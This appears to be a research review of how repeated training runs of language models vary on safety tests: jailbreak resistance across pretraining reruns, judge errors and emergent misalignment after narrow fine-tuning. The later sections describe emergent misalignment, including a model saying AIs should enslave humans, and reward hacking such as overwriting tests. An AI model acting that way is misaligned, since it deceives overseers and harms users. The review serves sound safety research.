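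Testing the best sibling run against the worst can produce a false difference, because five runs form ten pairs and some pair may look different by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Separate tests of all six pairs produced at least one false difference 19 percent of the time, although each test had an error rate of 5 percent. A single test of all four models together brought the rate back to about 5 percent. Mandujano Reyes treats each model's average as fixed, because people who compare products care about those particular products. Sibling runs are a sample from all the runs the recipe could produce, so the developer should treat the run as random and estimate its variance.

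### How shared prompts and repeated answers change the noise

The figure of 0.47 assumes 1,000 independent answers, which would be right if each run answered 1,000 newly chosen prompts once. Suppose instead that the test has 200 prompts with five answers each, and that a model fails half the time on 20 prompts and never on the other 180. Its failure rate is still 5 percent, but the measurement noise depends on whether the sibling runs are tested on the same prompts.

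| Test design | Noise variance (squared points) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 new prompts for each run, one answer each | 0.475 |
| The same 200 prompts for every run, five answers each | 0.25 |
| 200 new prompts for each run, five answers each | 1.375 |

When siblings share prompts, they all get the same 20 difficult requests. The noise then comes only from the answers to those 20, so the binomial formula gives nearly twice the true noise variance. When each run gets new prompts, one sibling might get 14 difficult requests and another 27. The formula then understates the noise, because five answers to one prompt carry less information than answers to five different prompts.

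The same effect helps in comparing two models. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the covariance is positive when both find the same prompts difficult. Wang works this out for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. For two models that solve about half the questions, an analysis that ignores the shared questions needs a gap of 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Pairing the results by question and averaging over repeated answers brings this down to between 2 and 4 points. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the gain on safety tests may be larger or smaller.

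A real difference between runs on one list of prompts may not carry over to other lists. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, most of the spread in test accuracy among the BERT runs was specific to the test set. The paper also reports that fully trained runs that did well on one part of the test data did no better than other runs on another part.

A developer can check a safety test in the same way by randomly splitting its prompts into two halves, keeping all versions of a request in the same half, and scoring every sibling on each half. If the siblings that do worse on one half also do worse on the other, the differences probably extend to similar prompts outside the test. The covariance between the two sets of scores estimates how much of the between-run variance would carry over to such prompts, though only roughly with five runs.

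### Comparing per-prompt profiles

Two siblings can have the same failure rate and fail on different prompts. To detect this, researchers compare *per-prompt profiles*, the lists of non-refusal rates for each prompt. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' rates on prompt i, and ā and b̄ are their averages, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²].

It equals 1 when the points (aᵢ, bᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line, and is near 0 when one model's rates do not help predict the other's.

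Sampling noise lowers this correlation even between two tests of the same model. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 answers per prompt. To measure the noise, they correlated each model's profile from the odd-numbered answers with its profile from the even-numbered ones. The correlation between the two halves, h, is the reliability of a profile based on 10 answers per prompt. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2h/(1 + h), estimates the reliability of a profile based on all 20. If h is 0.90, for example, the estimate is about 0.95.

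Spearman's correction then estimates what the correlation between two models would be without sampling noise:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Suppose two siblings' profiles correlate at 0.78 and have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.96. Dividing 0.78 by the square root of 0.95 × 0.96 (about 0.955) corrects for measurement noise and gives about 0.82. Most of the gap between 0.78 and 1 remains, so the siblings do fail on somewhat different prompts.

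Chang and colleagues could check the correction on twelve models that they had post-trained a second time from the same base models with the same seeds, changing only how the software divided the work among GPUs. The old and new profiles correlated at 0.945 on average, which is about the maximum possible given their reliabilities, and at 0.9999 after correction.

The correction is less trustworthy when reliability is low. If two models refuse nearly everything, their profiles are mostly zeros, and a few chance responses can change the result. An observed correlation of 0.30 with reliabilities of 0.35 and 0.40 becomes 0.80 after correction, and small errors in the reliabilities can push the corrected value above 1. When reliability is this low, the developer needs more answers per prompt or more difficult prompts.

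Two models' results can also be highly correlated when one model is less safe than the other. If one model's non-refusal rates on three prompts are 1, 5 and 20 percent and the other's are 2, 10 and 40 percent, the rates correlate perfectly although the second model complies twice as often. The developer should therefore report the failure rates alongside the correlation.

### Errors that siblings share

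Judge errors are harder to remove because they may not be random. In Larsen's study, the judge changed its label on only 0.2 percent of the prompts when Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers, but this consistency doesn't show that the labels were correct.

Researchers can use a second judge to look for labelling errors. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89 percent of the answers from two of the models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). When Larsen kept only the answers the judges agreed on, the flip rate fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. Up to about a third of the flips may come from labelling, although some of the discarded answers were probably real borderline cases. Two judges can also make the same mistake, so their agreement can't replace human labels.

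Chang and colleagues checked their judge, a model called WildGuard, against labels that two of them wrote by hand. On jailbreak prompts the judge counted 54.9 percent of the answers as non-refusals, and the researchers counted only 29.7 percent. The judge's *precision*, the share of its non-refusal labels that were right, was 0.528. Its *recall*, the share of real non-refusals that it found, was 0.977. The true rate follows from these:

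true rate = judged rate × precision / recall = 0.549 × 0.528 / 0.977 = 0.297.

Applying this formula to each sibling assumes that the judge has the same precision on all of them. If it does, a real gap of 5 points between two siblings appears as a gap of about 9 in the judge's labels. If the judge instead mislabels a fixed share of refusals, which would be about 37 percent in this audit, the same gap appears as only 3 points. The between-run standard deviation would be too large in the first case and too small in the second, so the developer needs human labels on answers from several siblings. Chang and colleagues found no differences in precision between models trained on different data, but they had only about 16 labelled answers per dataset and say that this result is no evidence that the judge errs equally on all the models.

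Shared errors can also bias Spearman's correction. Suppose the judge mistakes a certain kind of evasive story for compliance. The mistake appears in both halves of a model's answers, so it counts as reliable signal. If a sibling writes the same kind of story for the same prompts, the mistake also raises the correlation between the two models, and dividing by the reliabilities raises it further.

Chang and colleagues tested for this with four models, two from each of two pretraining runs. Two of the researchers labelled three answers from each model to 100 prompts, without knowing the judge's label or which model had written the answer. The correlation between models from the same pretraining run was higher than between models from different runs, by 0.203 using the judge's labels and by 0.156 using the human labels (95 percent interval 0.036 to 0.294). The judge's labels may have exaggerated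 the gap, but they did not create all of it.

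## Repeating pretraining: what happens to jailbreak resistance

A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in text meant to stop the model from refusing. Chang and colleagues asked whether the same jailbreaks would still work if a developer pretrained a model again on the same data and gave it the same safety training. They know of no earlier study that tested this. Other researchers had changed the seed of a later training stage, or had repeated pretraining without teaching the resulting models to refuse.

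Chang and colleagues started with 75 base models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), each with 1 billion parameters. Ai2 had trained them with 25 recipes that differ only in the pretraining text, using three seeds for each recipe. Chang and colleagues post-trained every base model twice, with the same public data and settings but a different seed each time, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge model labelled each of the roughly 9.6 million answers as a refusal or a non-refusal.

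The researchers then correlated the per-prompt profiles of every pair of models, using Spearman's correction to remove sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Pairs | Mean corrected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe and the base model | 75 | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| Only the recipe | 300 | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

### Which jailbreaks work

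A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and different pretraining text lowered it by only another 0.032. The first drop is 5.4 times the second, with a 95 percent interval of 4.0 to 7.2. The first drop was between 0.145 and 0.209 in all 25 recipes, so it doesn't come from one unusual body of text.

The squared correlation between two models' rates is the share of the variation in one model's rates that a linear prediction from the other's explains. That share is 97 percent for two models with the same base model, 66 percent for two with only the same recipe, and 61 percent for two with neither. A developer who pretrains again on the same text therefore gets a model whose weak points resemble the old model's only slightly more than if it had been trained on different text.

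Any two of these models would agree to some extent, because they all tend to refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks. The researchers could remove this shared tendency for 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates. They estimated how difficult each request and each template was for each model and subtracted both, leaving the model's response to the particular combination of request and template. On these prompts, the subtraction increased the gap in agreement between pairs that share a base model and pairs that share only a recipe from 0.210 to 0.525.

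Models from separate pretraining runs behaved more similarly on plain harmful requests than on jailbreaks. For the recipe that Chang and colleagues studied in most detail, the correlation was 0.890 on plain requests and 0.814 on jailbreaks.

The most effective jailbreaks also mostly worked on other models. The researchers took the tenth of the prompts that most often got past one model and tried them on another. When the two models shared a base model, the prompts worked 99.4 percent as often on the second as on the first. The figure was 93.1 percent when they shared only a recipe and 91.9 percent when they shared neither. A list of strong jailbreaks from one run is therefore a useful test of the next, but it may miss prompts that the old model usually refused and the new one doesn't.

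Individual prompts were less dependable. Chang and colleagues called a prompt reliable for a model if it worked at least nine times in ten. A prompt that was reliable for one model was also reliable for a second model 75.0 percent of the time if the two shared a base model, and 60.9 percent if they shared only a recipe. The first figure is well below 100 percent partly because each model gave only 20 answers per prompt, so a prompt near the cut-off could fall on either side by chance.

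### How often the models fail to refuse

The pretraining text mattered much more for a model's average non-refusal rate. Chang and colleagues split the variance of this average across the 150 models into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe (pretraining text) | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

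The intervals are wide because the experiment has only 25 recipes, with three pretraining runs each. They overlap so much that the pretraining run could matter more than the text. The evidence that all three sources contribute something is stronger than the evidence for how they rank.

The two sets of results fit together because a correlation ignores the average and an average ignores which prompts produced it. Suppose three models have these non-refusal rates, in percent, on four prompts. (The numbers are invented.)

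| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Model B | 30 | 10 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Model C | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 |

Models A and B have the same average compliance rate, but their profiles correlate at only 0.6. Models A and C correlate perfectly, although C complies more often on every prompt. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a new pretraining run mostly changed which prompts the model complied with more often, as between A and B. New pretraining text added little to that change but raised or lowered the average, as in model C. A new pretraining run also shifted the average, because the differences on thousands of prompts did not fully cancel out.

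A single model's average non-refusal rate, as labelled by the judge, typically lies 3.44 percentage points from its recipe's long-run average. The variance shares imply a standard deviation of about 2.7 points for the pretraining run and 2.1 for the post-training seed. If a developer repeats both stages with new seeds, the difference between the old and new models has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. That is large compared with the variation between recipes, whose averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When the researchers ranked two recipes using one model from each, the order disagreed with the recipes' six-model averages 23.4 percent of the time.

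A new post-training seed can change the average refusal rate while barely changing the profile. The researchers repeated preference training on OLMo 2 1B, another Ai2 model, using three seeds and starting from the same fine-tuned model each time. The refusal rate ranged from 29.7 to 37.3 percent on a set of harmless questions that look harmful, and from 46.6 to 52.9 percent on a set made up mostly of jailbreaks. The corrected correlation between profiles from different seeds was still at least 0.981. Repeating a run with the same seeds changed no refusal rate by more than 1.6 points, so most of the variation came from the order of the examples rather than hardware noise.

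In the same series of checks, Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce Ai2's post-training, starting from the base weights named in the model's documentation. After preference training, their model's refusal rates were within 3 points of those of Ai2's model at the same stage on all seven sets of prompts. But the two models' profiles had an uncorrected correlation of only 0.811 on harmful prompts, compared with 0.933 between two of the researchers' own post-training seeds. The refusal rates alone would not have revealed that Ai2 had fine-tuned a different set of weights from the same repository. When the researchers started from those weights, the correlation with Ai2's model rose to 0.949.

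### Rerunning pretraining with the same seed

Two models with the same base model share both its seed and its weights. To find out which makes their profiles agree, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of Ai2's base models twice more from the same seed, so the reruns had the same starting weights and data order as the original. They did not use deterministic software, so hardware noise could still affect each run.

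In a separate test of three short runs with the same seed, the weights differed after the first training step. By the end of the full reruns, the distance between a rerun's weights and the original's was about 94 percent of the distance between two runs with different seeds. On held-out text and standard benchmarks, the reruns scored like other models trained with the same recipe.

After post-training with the same recipe, the mean correlation between models was 0.814 for runs with different seeds, 0.844 for different runs with the same seed, and 0.985 for models with a shared base model. Sharing the seed therefore closed only about 18 percent of the gap between runs with different seeds and models with a shared base.

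Even that small advantage may not be real. Its interval of 0.021 to 0.040 accounts for variation in prompts but not in base models, and the comparison includes only a few base models. The first rerun also correlated more strongly with Ai2's runs from other seeds (0.828) than those runs did with one another. On harmless prompts, the correlation was lower for runs that shared a seed (0.819) than for runs that did not (0.851).

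Two further runs combined the starting weights of one base model with the data order of another. Models that shared only the starting weights or only the data order correlated at 0.822, and models that shared neither correlated at 0.823. Every pair with something in common included one run from Ai2's hardware and one from the researchers' own, which could have hidden a small effect. The full reruns make this unlikely, because the two trained on the same hardware matched each other only 0.011 better than the first matched Ai2's original, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

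The closely matched models therefore share one particular set of pretrained weights. A developer who wants the next assistant to have the same weak points as the last one has to keep the base model or reproduce it exactly.

### Attack rankings and fingerprints

People who test models for weaknesses often report which attack works best. Chang and colleagues ranked the 91 attack templates by success rate on one model, then checked whether the top template also ranked first on a second model. The same template came first in 67 percent of pairs that shared a base model (interval 55 to 79 percent), but in 27 percent of pairs that shared only the recipe (19 to 35 percent).

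The top-ranked template can easily change when several templates have similar success rates and each rate comes from only 5 to 24 prompts. This is why even models that share a base model disagreed on the top template a third of the time. The researchers also compared templates in pairs. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed in 2.2 percent of cases on a model with the same base, and in 25.3 percent on a model from another pretraining run of the recipe. Leads of more than 20 points reversed less often, but a new pretraining run still reversed 8.9 percent of them. The researchers decided to group the results by size of lead after seeing the data, but the differences are too large for that choice to explain.

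The profiles are distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched each run's other model to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct. With 50 randomly chosen prompts instead of the full set, an average of 98 percent were still correct, compared with a 1 in 75 chance of guessing correctly. Identifying the recipe was much harder. When a model's pretraining run had no model among the references, matching found the right recipe in 24 of 50 cases.

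This worked when the post-training seed changed but the post-training data and settings stayed the same. The experiment does not show whether the fingerprint would persist after a different kind of fine-tuning, such as a customer's.

### How far the result extends

The gap between a shared base model and a shared recipe also appeared in smaller models, at 0.204 for 150 million parameters, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for 1 billion. These results are too limited to extrapolate to a model hundreds of times larger. They come from one recipe with three pretraining runs at each size, and some of the smaller runs may have had different learning rates at the checkpoint tested, which could have made them differ more. The lower figure at 1 billion might still be the start of a trend, which would fit Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel's finding that larger models' word predictions converged more across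 seeds.

Changing the safety data made little difference to the gap. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public datasets, and the gap was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same base models and seeds with the original data. They did this for one recipe and left preference training unchanged.

The judge is a more serious weakness because it often labels refusals as compliance. The average non-refusal rate of the 150 models was 52.8 percent by its labels, but 27.8 percent (interval 23.0 to 32.4) after correcting for its precision. The correction hardly changes the correlations, with the gap falling from 0.173 to 0.168. However, the researchers used a single correction factor for each of the two prompt sources, so the correction cannot remove mistakes the judge makes on particular prompts.

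Two other checks address those mistakes. With a second judge model, the gap for the main recipe was 0.147 instead of 0.171. The hand labels for answers from four models, described in the previous section, also gave a smaller gap than the judge's labels, but it was still clearly above zero. The gap was also positive under each labeller's own labels from before the two discussed their disagreements (0.144 and 0.124). The pattern is therefore probably real, though the judge's mistakes may make it look somewhat larger than it is.

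All 150 models belong to one family, and their post-training stopped before reinforcement learning. They fail to refuse more than a quarter of the jailbreak prompts even after the correction. An assistant with much stronger safety training would have a profile of mostly zeros, and this experiment cannot show whether its few remaining failures would depend on the pretraining run in the same way.

### Other repeated pretraining runs

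The other collections of repeated runs contain more seeds or larger models, but no safety training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) contains ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate. Cohen's kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, around step 1,000, then fell and stayed near 0.5 until the end. Chang and colleagues found the same combination of similar totals and different individual answers for refusals.

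Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Their training loss had also spiked suddenly, so a developer could have spotted them from the loss alone. Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect this reflects small, unreliable tests more than real differences between the models.

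The largest models in this group are the ten 7-billion-parameter ones mentioned earlier. Madaan and colleagues pretrained them on 210 billion tokens each and changed only the seed for the initial weights. The checkpoints are not public, according to van der Wal and colleagues, so outsiders cannot give these models safety training and repeat the jailbreak experiment. Pretraining new ones would be expensive. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain each 1-billion-parameter model and about 30 to post-train it. Pretraining each 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining a 1-billion-parameter one, on an older type of chip.

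Zhong and colleagues (2021) found that a new pretraining seed for BERT added less disagreement on task predictions than a new fine-tuning seed did, which seems to contradict the jailbreak study. One possible reason is that BERT's fine-tuning seed usually also sets the starting weights of a new output layer, while Chang and colleagues' post-training seed changed only the order of the examples. Another is that task fine-tuning trains a model on the same kind of question it is tested on, while safety training can include only a few of the many ways to disguise a harmful request, so jailbreak resistance may depend more on what the base model already does. No experiment has separated these explanations, so developers can't yet assume that the pretraining run matters most for every kind of behaviour.

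### Behaviour that follows the base model

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) found that the base model had a similar influence on cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90 percent survival rate" to one with a "10 percent mortality rate". They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. They then scored every model on 32 biases and tested whether the scores grouped better by base model or by instruction data.

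They grouped better by base model. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are tighter and further apart. It was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Even the best score is low, so the groups overlap considerably. The researchers found the same ordering in other people's fine-tuned versions of two other base models, Llama 2 and Mistral.

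Some biases were also close to zero with one fine-tuning seed and much stronger with another. On average, bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did. Averaging over the three seeds recovered part of the pattern in the original fine-tuned models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

This result supports the idea that much of a base model's behaviour survives fine-tuning. It is weak evidence about pretraining runs that differ only in random choices, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and pretraining text. In their own fine-tuning runs, Itzhak and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights, which may have preserved more of the base model than full fine-tuning would.

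### Changing only the last pretraining data

Developers who change a recipe often leave most of pretraining unchanged. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested how much a small change at the end of pretraining can matter. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model that had been partly trained, on 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1 percent of the earlier amount, using a different source for each. One copy got ordinary web text, for example, and another got safety text in which harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers came with criticism and revisions. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals.

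Before preference training, the web copy refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2 percent, and their capability and instruction-following scores were also close. The researchers then gave every copy the same preference training, which rewarded helpful answers and was not intended to change refusals. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The seeds for the later stages do not explain this difference, since the standard deviation across three seeds was less than 1 point for each copy.

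Reinforcement learning on arithmetic had a similar effect. Both copies reached about 59 percent accuracy at finding greatest common divisors, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1, although the reward did not involve refusals. Testing the two copies after supervised fine-tuning would have given a developer no reason to expect this.

The order of the text also mattered. Two more copies were trained on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, preference training lowered the refusal rate by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 points when it came first.

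Lu and colleagues found that the effect shrank when the final text was a smaller part of pretraining. The safety copy's advantage over the web copy was 9.1 points when they made the copies after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion (with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds), and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. Replacing one small file near the end of a very long pretraining run may therefore have little effect of this kind.

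The safety copy's answers were also not clearly safer. A classifier's harmfulness ratings showed at most a weak difference between the two copies, and the safety copy refused more harmless questions that only looked dangerous.

These copies differ in the content of their final pretraining text, not just in their seed, and each kind of text had only one main copy. The three seeds covered only the later stages. Some of the difference between two copies could therefore be due to chance in that last stretch of pretraining, which a second copy trained on the same text would reveal. The safety text has something close to a second copy, because the researchers trained another version that read it once instead of about 2.3 times. That version kept refusing nearly as well. The effect also had the same direction in Pythia, a different family of models, where preference training lowered the refusal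 rate by 25.3 points after web text and by 10.5 after safety text. The evidence for the other sources is thinner. Synthetic educational text protected refusals on some tests and not others, and that result comes from a single copy.

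## Repeating narrow fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

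The 6,000 examples don't determine those answers, because a model that is malicious in general fits the examples as well as one that only writes insecure code. Sibling runs all learn the same narrow task, so any difference between them is in broad behaviour that nobody trained. Emergent misalignment is therefore a good test of whether sibling runs generalise alike.

### What the individual runs show

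Betley and colleagues trained ten models on insecure code with different seeds, and six models for each of three controls: secure code, the same insecure code requested for a legitimate reason, and training to accept harmful requests. None of the controls showed the effect in the main comparison, so it does not come from one unlucky seed.

The researchers combine the ten runs into averages with error bars. These do not show whether any single run stayed near zero. An average of 20 percent could come from ten runs near 20 percent, or from eight runs at 25 percent and two at zero.

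Establishing that a run is unaffected also takes many answers. The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, where about 5 percent of answers were misaligned, or 7 percent when the question included a code template. A reader who downloaded the fine-tuned weights sampled eight answers with the template, found no misaligned ones on general topics, and asked whether something was wrong. At a rate of 7 percent, a sample of eight would contain no misaligned answers 56 percent of the time. One of the researchers suggested sampling about 100 answers per question.

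Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, using three seeds per dataset. Every incorrect dataset caused substantial misalignment, while the matching correct datasets did not. In a closer comparison, eight models trained on incorrect advice gave misaligned answers between 56 and 71 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and the model trained on insecure code did so 20 percent of the time. The eight advice models learned from different datasets, so the spread in their scores reflects both data and seed. If each score comes from one run, the seed alone probably adds no more than a few points.

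*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) has the clearest results for individual seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each. Another model rated their answers to 240 prompts for alignment on a ten-point scale. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version, for the five models with a significant difference on at least one seed. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

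| Model | Parameters | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Qwen3-30B-Base showed a clear effect with one seed and almost no effect with the other. A developer who trained only with seed 100 would have found emergent misalignment in two models, but would have found it in five by training only with seed 200.

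The significance asterisks, however, exaggerate the disagreement between seeds. A gap of 1.34 points was not significant for one model, while a gap of 1.00 was for another, so some of the "unaffected" runs may have had noisier scores. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. Across the five models, the average gap is 1.8 points, and the two seeds imply a standard deviation of about 0.7. That standard deviation also includes sampling noise and run-to-run differences in the secure-code model, since each gap compares two trained models.

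Seed 200 gave the larger gap in all five models. This may be chance, since even if the seeds made no difference, one of the two would give the larger gap in all five models in about 1 in 16 such experiments. But if seed 200 put the examples in the same order for every model, that order may have been unusually harmful.

Schreiber and Goldstein write that they evaluated the models "with two random seeds", which could mean two training runs or two rounds of sampling from the same weights. They list a separate training history for each seed, which suggests separate runs. In those histories the misalignment appears late, usually after the model has learned most of the coding task, and the timing can differ between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. If a developer had stopped both runs at step 20,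 only one model would have passed the test.

### Evidence that runs reach the same result

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for a run that had learned the narrow data equally well but had come out better aligned. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Some schedules raised and lowered the rate repeatedly, in the hope that this would move the model to a different solution. If run A has training loss L_A and alignment score s_A, the researchers computed

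D = the largest value of s_A − s_B over all pairs of runs with L_A < L_B and s_A > s_B.

A large D would mean that some run fitted the data better than another and was still clearly better aligned. D shrank steadily as the researchers added test questions, as expected if the gap were mostly measurement noise.

This experiment varied the schedule, not the seed, and covered one model and one dataset. The result is still relevant to sibling runs, because a new schedule changes the weights from early in training and probably separates two runs at least as much as a new seed does. It applies only to runs with similar training loss. In most of Zhang and colleagues' other experiments, misalignment increased as the loss fell, so siblings that fitted the data to different degrees could still differ in misalignment.

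*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers a reason for runs to agree. It reports that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets all represent general misalignment by the same direction in their activations. The researchers could also make a model learn a narrow solution, in which it misbehaves only on the training topic, by adding a penalty to the training loss. But the general solution reached a lower loss and was less easily disturbed. The toy classifier favoured colour over shape for a similar reason.

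Runs that share a direction can still move different distances along it. For example, two models from these runs could become misaligned in the same way, but one could give misaligned answers 10 percent of the time and the other 30 percent.

### Evidence that small details of the data matter

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that a minor property of the training data, the length of the answers, changed the result a great deal. They trained one model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered after only 40 safe examples and stayed aligned when the risky advice returned, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again.

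Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of the training data but kept its content. They turned a question about exercise and blood donation, with its bad medical answer, into a request to complete a program that applied the same bad rule. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. Changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers for every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5 percent on average.

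Li and colleagues also dispute that all misaligned models share one direction. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. In one model, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. The directions may therefore converge only among datasets with a similar format.

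These results show that the outcome is sensitive to the data. Sensitivity to the seed is a separate claim. The outcome is sensitive to the data if changing the data changes the misalignment rate averaged over seeds, and sensitive to the seed if the rate varies between seeds when the data is fixed. For example, changing the format of the data could halve the misalignment rate even if models trained on the same format with different seeds never differed by more than a percentage point.

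The July and August papers therefore do not contradict the evidence from Betley and Wang that the effect recurs across seeds. Li and colleagues even found some evidence of stability. They measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the original model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the data drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. If researchers can predict the pattern before training starts, less of it can depend on the seed. But Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which would hide differences between runs on single prompts. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from the original model's activations and explained 20 to 50 percent of the variance. The rest could come from the training data, the seed or measurement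 noise.

If repairing a data file also makes the answers longer or changes their format, the repair could change the new model's behaviour more than a new seed would, even when the repaired content looks harmless.

### What a test of one seed leaves out

The largest comparison of models and datasets used one seed throughout. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called EMERGE and fine-tuned 8 open models on each of 13 datasets, for a total of 104 runs. They computed 95 percent intervals by resampling the test prompts. As they point out, these intervals show how much the scores might change with other prompts, but not with another run.

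The omission matters most for close rankings. EMERGE scores each model from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), averaged over the model's 13 runs. Gemma-3-4B scored 0.217 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.197, and their intervals do not overlap. If single runs have a between-run standard deviation of σ and seed effects are independent, the gap between two models has a standard error of σ√(2/13), or about 0.39σ, from the seeds alone. If σ were only 0.026, this standard error would be half the gap between Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-32B, and their ranking would be doubtful. The two most affected models scored 0.565 and 0.306, and the gap between them would still be more than twice its standard error if σ were ten times as large.

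At the other end, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. The choice of seed is unlikely to explain this, because the model barely changed in any of 13 runs. Domingues and colleagues suspect that its unusual architecture is the cause, since their fine-tuning method left part of the network untouched.

They also trained a control on correct answers for 12 of the datasets, with the same seed as the misaligned model. They argue that training randomness therefore cannot explain a difference between the two, but sharing a seed does not rule this out. A shared seed can give both runs the same order of examples and the same starting values for the added weights. But because the training answers differ, the weights diverge from the first batch, and another seed could have produced a larger or smaller gap.

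Models with equal misalignment rates can also misbehave in different ways, much as Chang and colleagues' models had similar refusal rates but different per-prompt profiles. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on eight commonly used questions. In 68 percent of pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight specific behaviours, most often deception. The models in each pair had different starting models, different datasets or both, so the figure is not an estimate of how often repeated runs of the same fine-tuning would differ this much.

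### How reinforcement learning can amplify an early accident

The fine-tuning experiments above used a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own random samples. This matters most for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might overwrite the tests meant to check its program.

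In an invented example, suppose a model tries such an exploit in 1 of every 1,000 answers and samples 64 answers at each training step. The chance of at least one exploit in a step is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6 percent. If the exploit appears, the grader rewards it, and the update makes it more likely. If each such update doubles the exploit's rate per answer, the chance of seeing it in the next step rises to 12 percent, then to 23 percent after another success, and the exploit soon appears in most answers.

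Chance mostly affects when a run first discovers the exploit. With the same training recipe and starting weights, about one run in eight would find it within two steps, and one in ten would still not have found it after 36 steps.

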